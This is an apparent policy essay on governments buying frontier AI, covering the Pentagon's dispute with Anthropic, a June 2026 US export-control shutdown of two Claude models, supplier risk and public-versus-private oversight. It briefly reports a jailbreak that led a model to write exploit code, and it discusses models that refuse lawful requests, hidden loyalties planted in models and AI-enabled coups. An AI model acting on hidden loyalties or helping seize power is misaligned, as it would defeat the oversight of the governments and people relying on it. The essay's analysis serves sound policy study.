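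The government's threat was too large to fit the standard model. A private customer can threaten to withdraw its own business, which here meant a contract worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's maximum value. It made the estimate for a lawsuit, so the figure may be high, but more than 100 of its corporate customers had contacted it with concerns about the government's actions. Lin drew a similar legal distinction, reasoning that any customer might end a contract, but that making a public example of a company to deter others is an exercise of sovereign power.

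Invoking the Defense Production Act would have been a further step. A host state that can force a laboratory to supply its model gains some of the control that comes with ownership without paying for a training run. But a state can most easily compel a company to hand over what it already has. If Claude really was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, making it suitable would have required more research and training, and officials would have struggled to tell whether reluctant engineers were doing their best. A Swiss ministry has no such power over an American laboratory, and it has to worry that Washington might use its powers against the supplier, as it did with export controls in June.

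Anthropic did not give in to the pressure. Most of its customers were outside the government, and Judge Lin blocked the measures within a month. The government argued that the company's growing revenue showed it had suffered little harm, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction.

The effects on other vendors may last longer. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. In its share prospectus that autumn, Anthropic warned that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of actual losses. But investors in any laboratory can now see that selling to the US military carries a political risk.

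### How long it took to replace Claude

Competition between vendors allowed the Pentagon to quickly get terms that Anthropic had refused for months. Hegseth had told Anthropic that there were "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI soon announced a deal. Days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that they "don't get to weigh in" on which military actions were right, according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff.

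The Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's limits only because Anthropic's rivals were willing to sell on other terms. If every leading laboratory had insisted on the same two limits, having several vendors would not have helped. Such a situation is plausible, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The General Services Administration immediately removed it from its shared AI platform, and the Treasury had stopped using it by the end of the following week. An Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with the company switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work. However, agencies can block access to a tool quickly, so these dates don't show how long staff took to get equally good help from another one.

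The Pentagon's 180-day deadline is a better guide to how difficult the harder cases are, but it does not show what happened. There are conflicting accounts of what followed. Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but the government's lawyers told Lin in the summer that the company had not lost its federal contracts. The injunction probably explains part of the difference, since for several months it returned matters to where they stood on 27 February.

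The government also still wanted Anthropic's newest work. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was releasing to selected users for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it around that time. The order to remove Anthropic's products had come only weeks earlier. Rival models could take over much of Claude's everyday work, but evidently not all the specialised jobs.

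Lin's order gives no figure for what the change cost the government. Some of the cost fell on contractors that had built Claude into products for agencies. Their trade associations described cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and products that needed re-engineering. The Pentagon's main expense was probably testing and approving a replacement to use on sensitive networks. It could have done much of that work before the dispute, when it had no deadline.

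If the Pentagon had already approved a second model, it could have moved its most urgent work there as soon as the talks failed. Its deals with OpenAI and xAI gave it other suppliers for far less than it would cost to train a frontier model.

### Running a model on government machines

After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon spoke of putting "multiple LLMs" into "government-owned environments". The second phrase describes where the models run, and the evidence suggests that companies had trained them, although some reports took the statement to mean that the Pentagon was building its own. Hegseth spoke of choosing other vendors, one of which was OpenAI, and Lin's account of the record mentions no model that the department had trained itself.

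The military had already been using Claude in much the same way. Anthropic supplied a finished model to the department or its main contractor. The department and the cloud provider tested it before installation, and Anthropic could not see users' prompts afterwards. This arrangement protected the Pentagon from a sudden shutdown, but the dispute still arose because the licence did not permit two uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and relied on the Pentagon to respect them.

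An "any lawful use" clause transfers those decisions to the government. In Grossman and Hart's terms, it gives the state the residual control rights over how the model is used, while the vendor keeps them over how it trains the next one. The clause removes contractual limits but does not change the model's trained behaviour. Claude might still refuse a lawful request, or do the task badly, because of how Anthropic had trained it. The D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on such refusals.

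Testing before installation will catch many of these refusals, but probably not all. To correct the rest, the Pentagon would have to ask the vendor for a new version or retrain the model itself, which would require the weights, permission to change them and engineers who knew how.

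## When another government can cut off the supply

The Pentagon and Anthropic could each end their relationship, and American judges could rule on how they did it. A foreign ministry that buys the same model also depends on the US government, which is not a party to the contract but can forbid the vendor to fulfill it. The ministry cannot solve this by drafting a better contract, because no vendor can promise to disobey its own country's law, and commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier that stops because the law requires it.

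Signing up several vendors helps only up to a point. Let q be the chance that a vendor fails the buyer in a given year for its own reasons, and g the chance that the home government cuts off all the vendors at once. With n vendors that fail independently, the chance of having no supplier is

g + (1 − g)qⁿ.

Suppose q is 10 per cent and g is 2 per cent. The buyer's risk is 11.8 per cent with one vendor, 3.0 per cent with two and 2.1 per cent with three. These numbers are invented, but adding vendors from the same country never brings the risk below g, whatever values are used.

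### What the home government can do

US export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can impose this requirement on a single company overnight by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under the rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country.

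These rules are easy to apply to model weights, because whoever receives the weights has the technology itself. They are harder to apply to a hosted model, because the user sends prompts and gets answers without ever receiving the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it.

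Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training on the answers, which is known as distillation. It could also reply that some answers, such as help with building tools for cyberattacks, might themselves count as controlled technology. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the first reply is weak because the rules on deemed exports exempt compiled software, even though engineers can partly reconstruct its source code.

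Sanctions target particular people, companies or countries, and they apply more clearly to services. The US Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from the main sanctions statute, and a model's answers may qualify.

Even while a service keeps running, data-access laws may let the vendor's home government read what passes through it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee French public data would never reach US authorities without French consent. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them with keys that only they hold, but a hosted model ordinarily needs the unencrypted prompt to produce an answer.

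How much damage these powers can do depends on where the weights are.

| Power | Hosted model | Licensed weights on the buyer's machines | Open weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Can end access within hours | Can block delivery and updates, but the copy still runs | Little effect |
| Sanctions | Can end service to those listed | Can end support and perhaps the licence | Can stop US firms from helping |
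| Data-access order | Can reach prompts and files the vendor holds | Little to hand over if the vendor has no access | Nothing for the developer to hand over |

China also has an export-control law, so a ministry that switched to a Chinese company's hosted model would replace its dependence on one foreign government with dependence on another. If it downloaded the company's open weights instead, neither government could take back its copy.

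### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had been supplying Mythos, its model for cyber defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In early June it expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the EU was among them, and *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government gained access the same month.

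On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. He gave no reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

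The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the finding narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

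Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations in circulation: that Anthropic had shared Mythos with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and that the order continued the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to. A foreign buyer could hardly have predicted this decision and, because the reason for it is still disputed, can't easily predict the next one.

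Britain spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. An anonymous source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Administration officials were likewise indicating that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). At the G7 summit in France that week, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the strongest models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, raised European access directly with Anthropic's chief executive (Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026).

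The first users to get a model back were American. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but Fable remained unavailable. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

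On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the US government. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer. The company promised officials earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

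The settlement changed the product foreign customers were buying, although they took no part in it. Anthropic trained a new filter that, in more than 99 per cent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found. It acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It had already begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A foreign agency that uses Fable therefore leaves a month of prompts with a company that has agreed to report malicious activity to the US government.

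The courts had little time to help. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model isn't an export, and Commerce dropped the controls a week later. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight such orders in court, but this may not help their European customers much. Anthropic disagreed with its order and still complied the same evening. A vendor that complies while it sues would leave its customers without supply until it won, which could take months.

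### Who gets the strongest models

The US government can also limit access before a model goes on general sale. In late June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' details, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the process was not "optimal". This kind of restriction is harder for a foreign ministry to contest than a cut-off, because the ministry has no contract for a model it has never been offered.

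An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. By mid-July the government's role seemed to have grown. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, summarises a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for which partners could use their strongest models, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. Both may be right in a sense, because a company that has just had two models shut down may not feel free to refuse a voluntary scheme.

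The allies wanted their access to AI clarified before the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. The European Commission was still trying to get Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Commission's spokesman said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", which suggests that Brussels feared it would have to weaken regulation in exchange for access. AI access was not expected to be a major topic in the formal talks. An official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly, and a former head of NATO cyber policy predicted that allies would raise the subject informally. Jeanne Shaheen, a US senator, planned to attend partly to reassure the allies.

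In August the leading American laboratories agreed to a framework for government review of new models. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the public does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. The EU did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos until September (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)).

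Foreign buyers can use Fable again, and some can use Mythos. But Lutnick's letter of 30 June lets him bring the controls back, and buyers cannot look up the conditions for getting the next model.

### The Criminal Court and Starlink

People who warn about this risk often cite and overstate two earlier cases. In February 2025, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft confirmed that the sanctioned official had been disconnected, but said it had been in touch with the court throughout and had never stopped serving the court itself. The court still decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

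Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is mostly a case of a vendor withholding service. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but corrected this after Musk said there had been none. Musk also said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered existing coverage shut off elsewhere in Ukraine in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

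Reuters separately reported in February 2025 that American negotiators seeking a deal over Ukraine's minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's access to Starlink. Musk called the report false. If it was true, it is the closest of these examples to a hold-up, because a private company's home government used the company's service to bargain for something that was not in the customer's contract.

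### What the shutdown cost and what could have replaced the models

The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. They can't have built much on it, because it had been on sale for only three days. Most users could go back to the model they had used the week before, since Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still running. We can therefore learn from the June cutoff how fast a government can act, but much less about how much damage a cutoff could do. A ministry whose agents had run on one model for two years would lose much more.

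A second American vendor was enough to maintain supply this time because the order named two models from one company. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the home government would cut off every vendor, which did not happen. But once officials were also limiting GPT-5.6, a buyer that wanted the newest model could no longer count on getting it from a rival laboratory.

Mythos was harder to replace. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to drop the controls because they hampered the search for software flaws. The letter also called Anthropic's models only an incremental advance on their rivals, which somewhat weakens the complaint. Some American firms, such as Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to the earlier preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin,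 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Approved US organisations waited two weeks for Mythos 5, while the EU waited about three months. That is a long delay when attackers may also be getting better tools, though nobody can say how many attacks a quicker return would have prevented.

A domestic model would have handled everyday work about as well as any other substitute, and a state running its own weights would not have needed anyone's permission to continue. It could have replaced Mythos only if it were nearly as good at finding flaws. The United Kingdom has a £500 million fund for home-grown AI but no frontier model. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 matched Fable on the reported vulnerabilities does not show that Kimi could replace Mythos, because those vulnerabilities were easy ones.

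A state that trained its own model would still need foreign chips, which fall under the same US export controls. Losing a hosted model takes hours, but a state that can't buy new chips can keep using the ones it has. It would fall behind over several years, during which it could negotiate or look for other suppliers. Owning both a model and the machines to run it therefore protects a state from suddenly losing the use of a model, even if every chip came from abroad. Running an open-weight model on the same machines gives the same protection without the cost of training.

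Austria has urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic itself (Abdullahi (2026), in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). A data centre in Vienna would offer little protection on its own, because the June order applied to the company and to foreign users wherever they were. Moving the company would offer more, but it would have to take its model weights with it, and the US Commerce Department could require a licence for that.

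### Does mutual dependence protect the buyer?

Some readers will find the events of June reassuring, because access to Fable returned in under three weeks, Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and the United States had strong reasons to settle. Rozenshtein expected a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Froman observes that Washington wants its allies to build on American technology, and that a country that fears losing access may accept a worse model to be independent. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that Chinese competitors gained ground during the shutdown. The allies also have some leverage through the EU's large market and ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

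There is good reason to doubt that a cut-off of ordinary commercial models would last long, since American companies would lose a great deal of revenue and lobby hard to get it back. This argument is weaker for small states such as Iceland, which account for little of the companies' revenue, and for models like Mythos, which go to few customers and so earn little abroad. In late June the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and officials who think of them that way won't put export earnings first.

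Mutual dependence also takes time to work. It took 18 days to bring Fable back, a delay that would be a nuisance for an office that uses a model to draft letters. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said during the shutdown that the most capable models were already in use in drones and counter-drone systems. A defence ministry can't wait 18 days for those, so for that work it needs a model on its own machines, tested beforehand, even if it is weaker. It can still rent a better model for its paperwork.

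## Oversight: who can inspect and restrain the system

A government with reliable access to a model still has to know whether it is safe and secure enough for the job, and somebody has to be able to stop officials who misuse it. Developers make many of the relevant decisions, such as how long to test the model and how well to guard its weights, and no contract can list them all.

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny ask when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should hire a contractor. Like Grossman and Hart, they start from residual control rights, but focus on aspects of quality that a contract cannot specify. Their main example is prisons.

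### Cutting costs and improving quality

In the model, a manager runs a facility and can put effort into two things. Effort e goes into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i goes into new ideas, which add β(i) to quality after paying for themselves. As in Grossman and Hart's theory, the contract cannot cover these efforts. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. Society does best when the manager maximises

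c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

A contractor who owns the facility can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the savings. To earn anything from an improvement, the contractor has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and equal bargaining leaves the contractor half of the gain. The contractor therefore maximises

c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i.

The government bears all of the harm, b(e), so the contractor ignores it and cuts costs too far. The contractor also innovates too little.

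A public employee needs the government's permission for either kind of change, so the two bargain over the saving minus the harm. The employee gets less than half, because the government could hire somebody else to carry out part of the idea. If λ is the fraction of the value that depends on keeping this employee, the employee maximises

(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

The table shows where each of them stops. A prime marks the gain from one more unit of effort. This gain shrinks as effort rises, so a higher number on the right means stopping sooner.

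| | Cost-cutting stops when | Innovation stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Contractor | c′ = 1 | β′ = 2 |
| Public employee | c′ − b′ = 2/λ | β′ = 2/λ |

In-house provision is better when the employee's choices give a higher total in the first formula than the contractor's do. Hart and colleagues show that this happens when the harm from cost-cutting is nearly as large as the savings, and either innovation matters little or employees are so hard to replace that they innovate almost as much as a contractor would.

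Suppose cost-cutting saves $20√e million but lowers the value of quality by three-quarters of that amount, innovation adds $20√i million, and λ is 0.8.

| | Contractor | Public employee | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs | 100 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Costs saved | 200 | 20 | 50 |
| Harm to quality | 150 | 15 | 37.5 |
| Effort on innovation | 25 | 16 | 100 |
| Gain from innovation | 100 | 80 | 200 |
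| Net benefit | 25 | 68 | 106.25 |

The public employee wins here, 68 to 25, even though the employee does too little of everything. If innovation were worth three times as much, the contractor would win, 625 to 580. With the original value of innovation, the contractor would also win if each dollar saved caused less than about 46 cents of harm.

A frontier laboratory can cut costs in harmful ways, such as running a safety test for a week instead of a month or delaying an expensive upgrade to the security around its weights. It saves money immediately, and a customer may not notice the difference for years. Some of the harm may fall on people who never bought the model, so even well-informed customers would not punish the laboratory for all of it. The theory therefore favours public employees for testing and security. For capability gains it favours the contractor, and more strongly than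 in the prison case, because a laboratory has other customers who will reward its improvements. A state can combine the two by buying the model and employing its own testers.

Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters so much. They favour public provision of foreign policy because nobody can write down in advance what diplomats will have to do. AI resembles both cases, since an agency can specify how many known software flaws a model should find but can't specify what good advice would be in a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

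Hart and colleagues' model assumes that a cost cut never does harm worth more than the money it saves. That is doubtful for an AI system that could help someone attack a power grid, and dropping the assumption strengthens the case for doing the work in-house. The model also assumes that officials serve the public, but a minister who has promised to launch a national AI system before an election has as much reason to shorten the tests as a laboratory racing its rivals. When Hart and colleagues allow for self-interested politicians, corruption leads to too much contracting out and patronage leads to too little.

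Their evidence from prisons fits the theory but is limited. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries over 15 months, against 21 and 51 at two public ones, though the three may have recorded injuries differently. In New Jersey, a company called ESMOR underbid a competitor to run an immigrant detention centre and, as the contract allowed, hired guards whose experience was in guarding warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract's terms on training, and the immigration service had done little about it. A government can therefore lose the protection of its contract if it checks compliance poorly.

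### Probity and inherently governmental work

Williamson's *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999) gives a different reason for keeping diplomats on the public payroll. It describes foreign affairs as a "sovereign transaction" whose special hazard is a lack of probity, meaning loyalty and honesty in carrying out the task. A president needs envoys who report bad news accurately and follow a change of policy wholeheartedly. A profit-seeking firm could do neither and still meet every term of its contract. Economists usually count civil servants' secure jobs and weak financial incentives as faults, but people with little to gain from cutting corners are less likely to do so. Williamson still regarded the public bureau as a last resort, for when markets and regulated firms have failed.

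Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, object that the transaction cost framework is underdeveloped and deals mostly with sovereign administration, making it unsuitable for services such as water supply. Most government uses of AI are closer to water supply than to diplomacy. An ordinary contract can handle any probity problems posed by a chatbot that explains parking permits, but not those posed by a model that briefs a foreign minister every morning, because a slight slant in what it leaves out could go unnoticed for years. Public ownership would let officials choose and examine that model's training. This would help only if they knew what to look for, and it would not make the model loyal.

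US law reserves some work for public employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Commanding troops and directing intelligence operations qualify. Contractors may gather information and give advice, as long as officials make the decisions. The government may therefore buy a company's model and use it for advice on almost anything.

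If an official approves hundreds of a model's recommendations a day and cannot judge any of them, the model is in effect making the decisions, even though the official formally makes them. White House budget office guidance from 2011 addressed a similar problem with contractors by telling agencies to keep enough skilled employees to stay in control of the contractors' work. The same advice applies to models, including those the state builds.

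### What officials and outsiders can see

How much officials can inspect depends on the arrangement, and so does who can stop them.

| Arrangement | What officials can examine | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's API | Answers, and any logs the vendor shares | The agency, the vendor or the vendor's government |
| Vendor's model on government machines | Answers and full logs; weights if the licence allows | The agency; the vendor can only withhold updates or sue |
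| Open-weight model | Weights and logs, sometimes training data | The agency |
| State-built model | Everything | The agency and whoever controls it |

Testers who have a model's weights can run it without the vendor watching, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and study its internal workings. They still can't read the model's intentions directly from the weights. Training data and records of post-training help them work out why the model behaves as it does.

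When officials use a model through an API, the vendor usually has the logs of what they did and may notice misuse. On a classified network, the government has the logs and the vendor sees nothing, as with Claude at the Pentagon. Moving a model onto government machines therefore lets officials inspect the model more closely but makes it harder for outsiders to see how officials use it.

Freedom-of-information law only partly makes up for this. The US law covers records that an agency has obtained and controls, so a laboratory's internal test reports are generally not covered. Even when the agency has them, it can withhold confidential commercial information. Public ownership would weaken that reason for withholding them, but the agency could still classify the records, and for a military model it probably would.

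Courts can restrain a system only if someone is able to sue. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public in such detail because Anthropic was a separate company with the lawyers and the motive to sue. A public laboratory ordinarily can't sue its own ministry, so the same disagreement might have stayed secret unless someone leaked it. But a legislature can send auditors into a public laboratory and question its managers under oath. This power matters most to states that would otherwise buy from foreign vendors. A Swiss parliamentary committee can summon the head of a Swiss laboratory, but it can't compel an engineer in San Francisco to appear.

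### Digital escorts and a hacked personnel agency

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft satisfied the rule by using "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. An engineer abroad described a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort copied the engineer's commands into the government's system.

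The arrangement had lasted nearly a decade and covered the most sensitive unclassified data. Many escorts lacked the skill to recognise a harmful command, and one told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Microsoft pointed to other safeguards, including audit logs. The reporting established that spies could have exploited the arrangement, but did not establish that any had done so.

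Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company had submitted in February 2025. Two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explained that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel". The plan mentioned neither China nor foreign engineers, and the Pentagon's IT agency accepted it. John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the department, called the affair a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". Microsoft had hired and paid an outside firm, Kratos, to assess its security, as the government's rules allow. Kratos denied that the payment influenced its work.

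This closely matches the cost-cutting in Hart and colleagues' model. Microsoft could use its existing global workforce, while the government bore the risk. According to ProPublica, Hegseth said the programme had complied with contracting rules but still exposed the department to unacceptable risk. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work after the first report. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reports that the Pentagon banned the practice for all its vendors that September. ProPublica found that Microsoft had also used China-based support for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

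Government-run systems can fail just as badly. The US Office of Personnel Management, which kept records on federal employees, ran its own systems with some help from contractors. Its inspector general had reported serious security weaknesses since 2007. In November 2014 the inspector general reported that 11 systems were running without valid security approval and recommended that the agency consider shutting them down. The agency kept them running because other work depended on them. In 2015 it announced that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

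Much of the theft happened before the November report, and the hackers used a contractor's stolen login, so the theft can't be blamed entirely on one ignored recommendation or on public ownership. But congressional investigators concluded that basic precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, could have prevented or at least limited it.

Pentagon officials could have ended the escort arrangement but did not know about it. Inspectors at the personnel agency published its weaknesses but had no authority to make anyone fix them. A state laboratory would make dangerous shortcuts easier to discover, because its inspectors could look without first thinking of exactly the right question. It would still need an inspector who could halt a launch against the minister's wishes, and few governments give anyone that power over their own projects.

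### The dispute over concentrated power

Hart and colleagues use an extreme example to explain why nobody seriously proposes privatising the armed forces. A company that owned a country's nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid a huge sum. A general could do the same, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for the company to break its contract. A company whose model helps to run an army's drones would have some of the same power if it could disable the model or had planted hidden instructions in it.

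Public ownership removes this private influence over the state's use of force. It also removes the vendor's power to refuse certain uses, which Anthropic exercised when it kept two limits on military use of Claude. Whether that is a gain depends on how much one trusts current and future governments.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considered the most centralised option, merging the leading Western laboratories. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A merger would end the race among these laboratories but might push China to race harder. It might make the model weights easier to protect, or make the project a bigger target. Hadshar and Davidson were uncertain about the overall effect on racing or security. They were more confident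 that a merger would concentrate power, because the project would have no Western rival and everyone else would have less to bargain with. On balance, they opposed it.

People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues. A head of state could then deploy AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone at a developer could also train a hidden loyalty into a model that governments later adopt, or a small group could keep powerful capabilities to itself. Public ownership makes it harder for a company to plant a hidden loyalty, but it makes the other two routes easier if the same people control the army and the only advanced model.

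Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument relies on reasoning about future systems and on the history of ordinary coups. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that would be useful even if the risk is small: independent audits for hidden loyalties, military AI from more than one developer, and no centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

Adam Thierer opposes government ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He groups nationalisation with milder proposals, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to own half of the large AI companies and the Trump administration's reported talks about taking stakes in them. In his view, markets discover which ideas work, whereas under public ownership officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He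 also sees a danger to free speech, and prefers to address AI's risks through general regulation and broad taxes. His argument is strongest against ownership stakes, because a government that profits from a laboratory has a financial reason to go easy on it and would therefore oversee it less well than a government that only buys from it.

Supporters of public AI think the present arrangement already concentrates too much power in companies. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that the US government should build and run its own AI, including the computing and the models, instead of relying on a handful of firms. They expect this to make the government less dependent and to give it staff who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. In 2026, the commentator Ezra Klein proposed a government-developed "public option". The Washington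 Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) attacks his proposal, arguing that people rightly doubt the government's ability even to regulate AI.

Much of the disagreement can be resolved by considering how many developers would remain. A public laboratory that competes with private ones adds an independent organisation, whereas nationalising the private laboratories or merging them into one project leaves fewer. The concentration argument is therefore strong against a single national project but weak against a public model that is one of many.

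For an army, however, the number of laboratories in the country matters less than whose models the army runs. If it relies entirely on the state's own model, no outside supplier can refuse its requests. A vendor's refusal was never a very strong check, since the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. But a state that gives up this check should replace it, for example with legal limits on what the model may do and logs that the legislature's auditors can read.

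These dangers are greatest in the United States and China, which have both the leading laboratories and the most powerful armed forces. A country like Iceland could not by itself build a model strong enough to enable a coup, so it has more reason to worry about a hidden loyalty in a model it imports.

### The testing skill a buyer needs

A state that only buys models can still reduce the harm from its vendors' shortcuts if it has people who can find them. In the numerical example, if better testing lets the government forbid the worst shortcuts, so that each dollar saved does 40 cents of harm instead of 75, the contractor's net benefit rises from 25 to 95 and the public employee's from 68 to 87. Buying then becomes the better choice if the extra cost of supervising a vendor is less than 8, the difference between the two. A testing team costs far less than a frontier training run, so most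 states should probably set one up first, whether or not they decide to build.

The team has to write the agency's own evaluations, try to make the model misbehave, and test it again after every update. Its members need enough technical knowledge to recognise an evasive answer from a vendor, which the digital escorts and the officials who approved them lacked. Someone also has to be willing to delay a deployment because of what the team finds.

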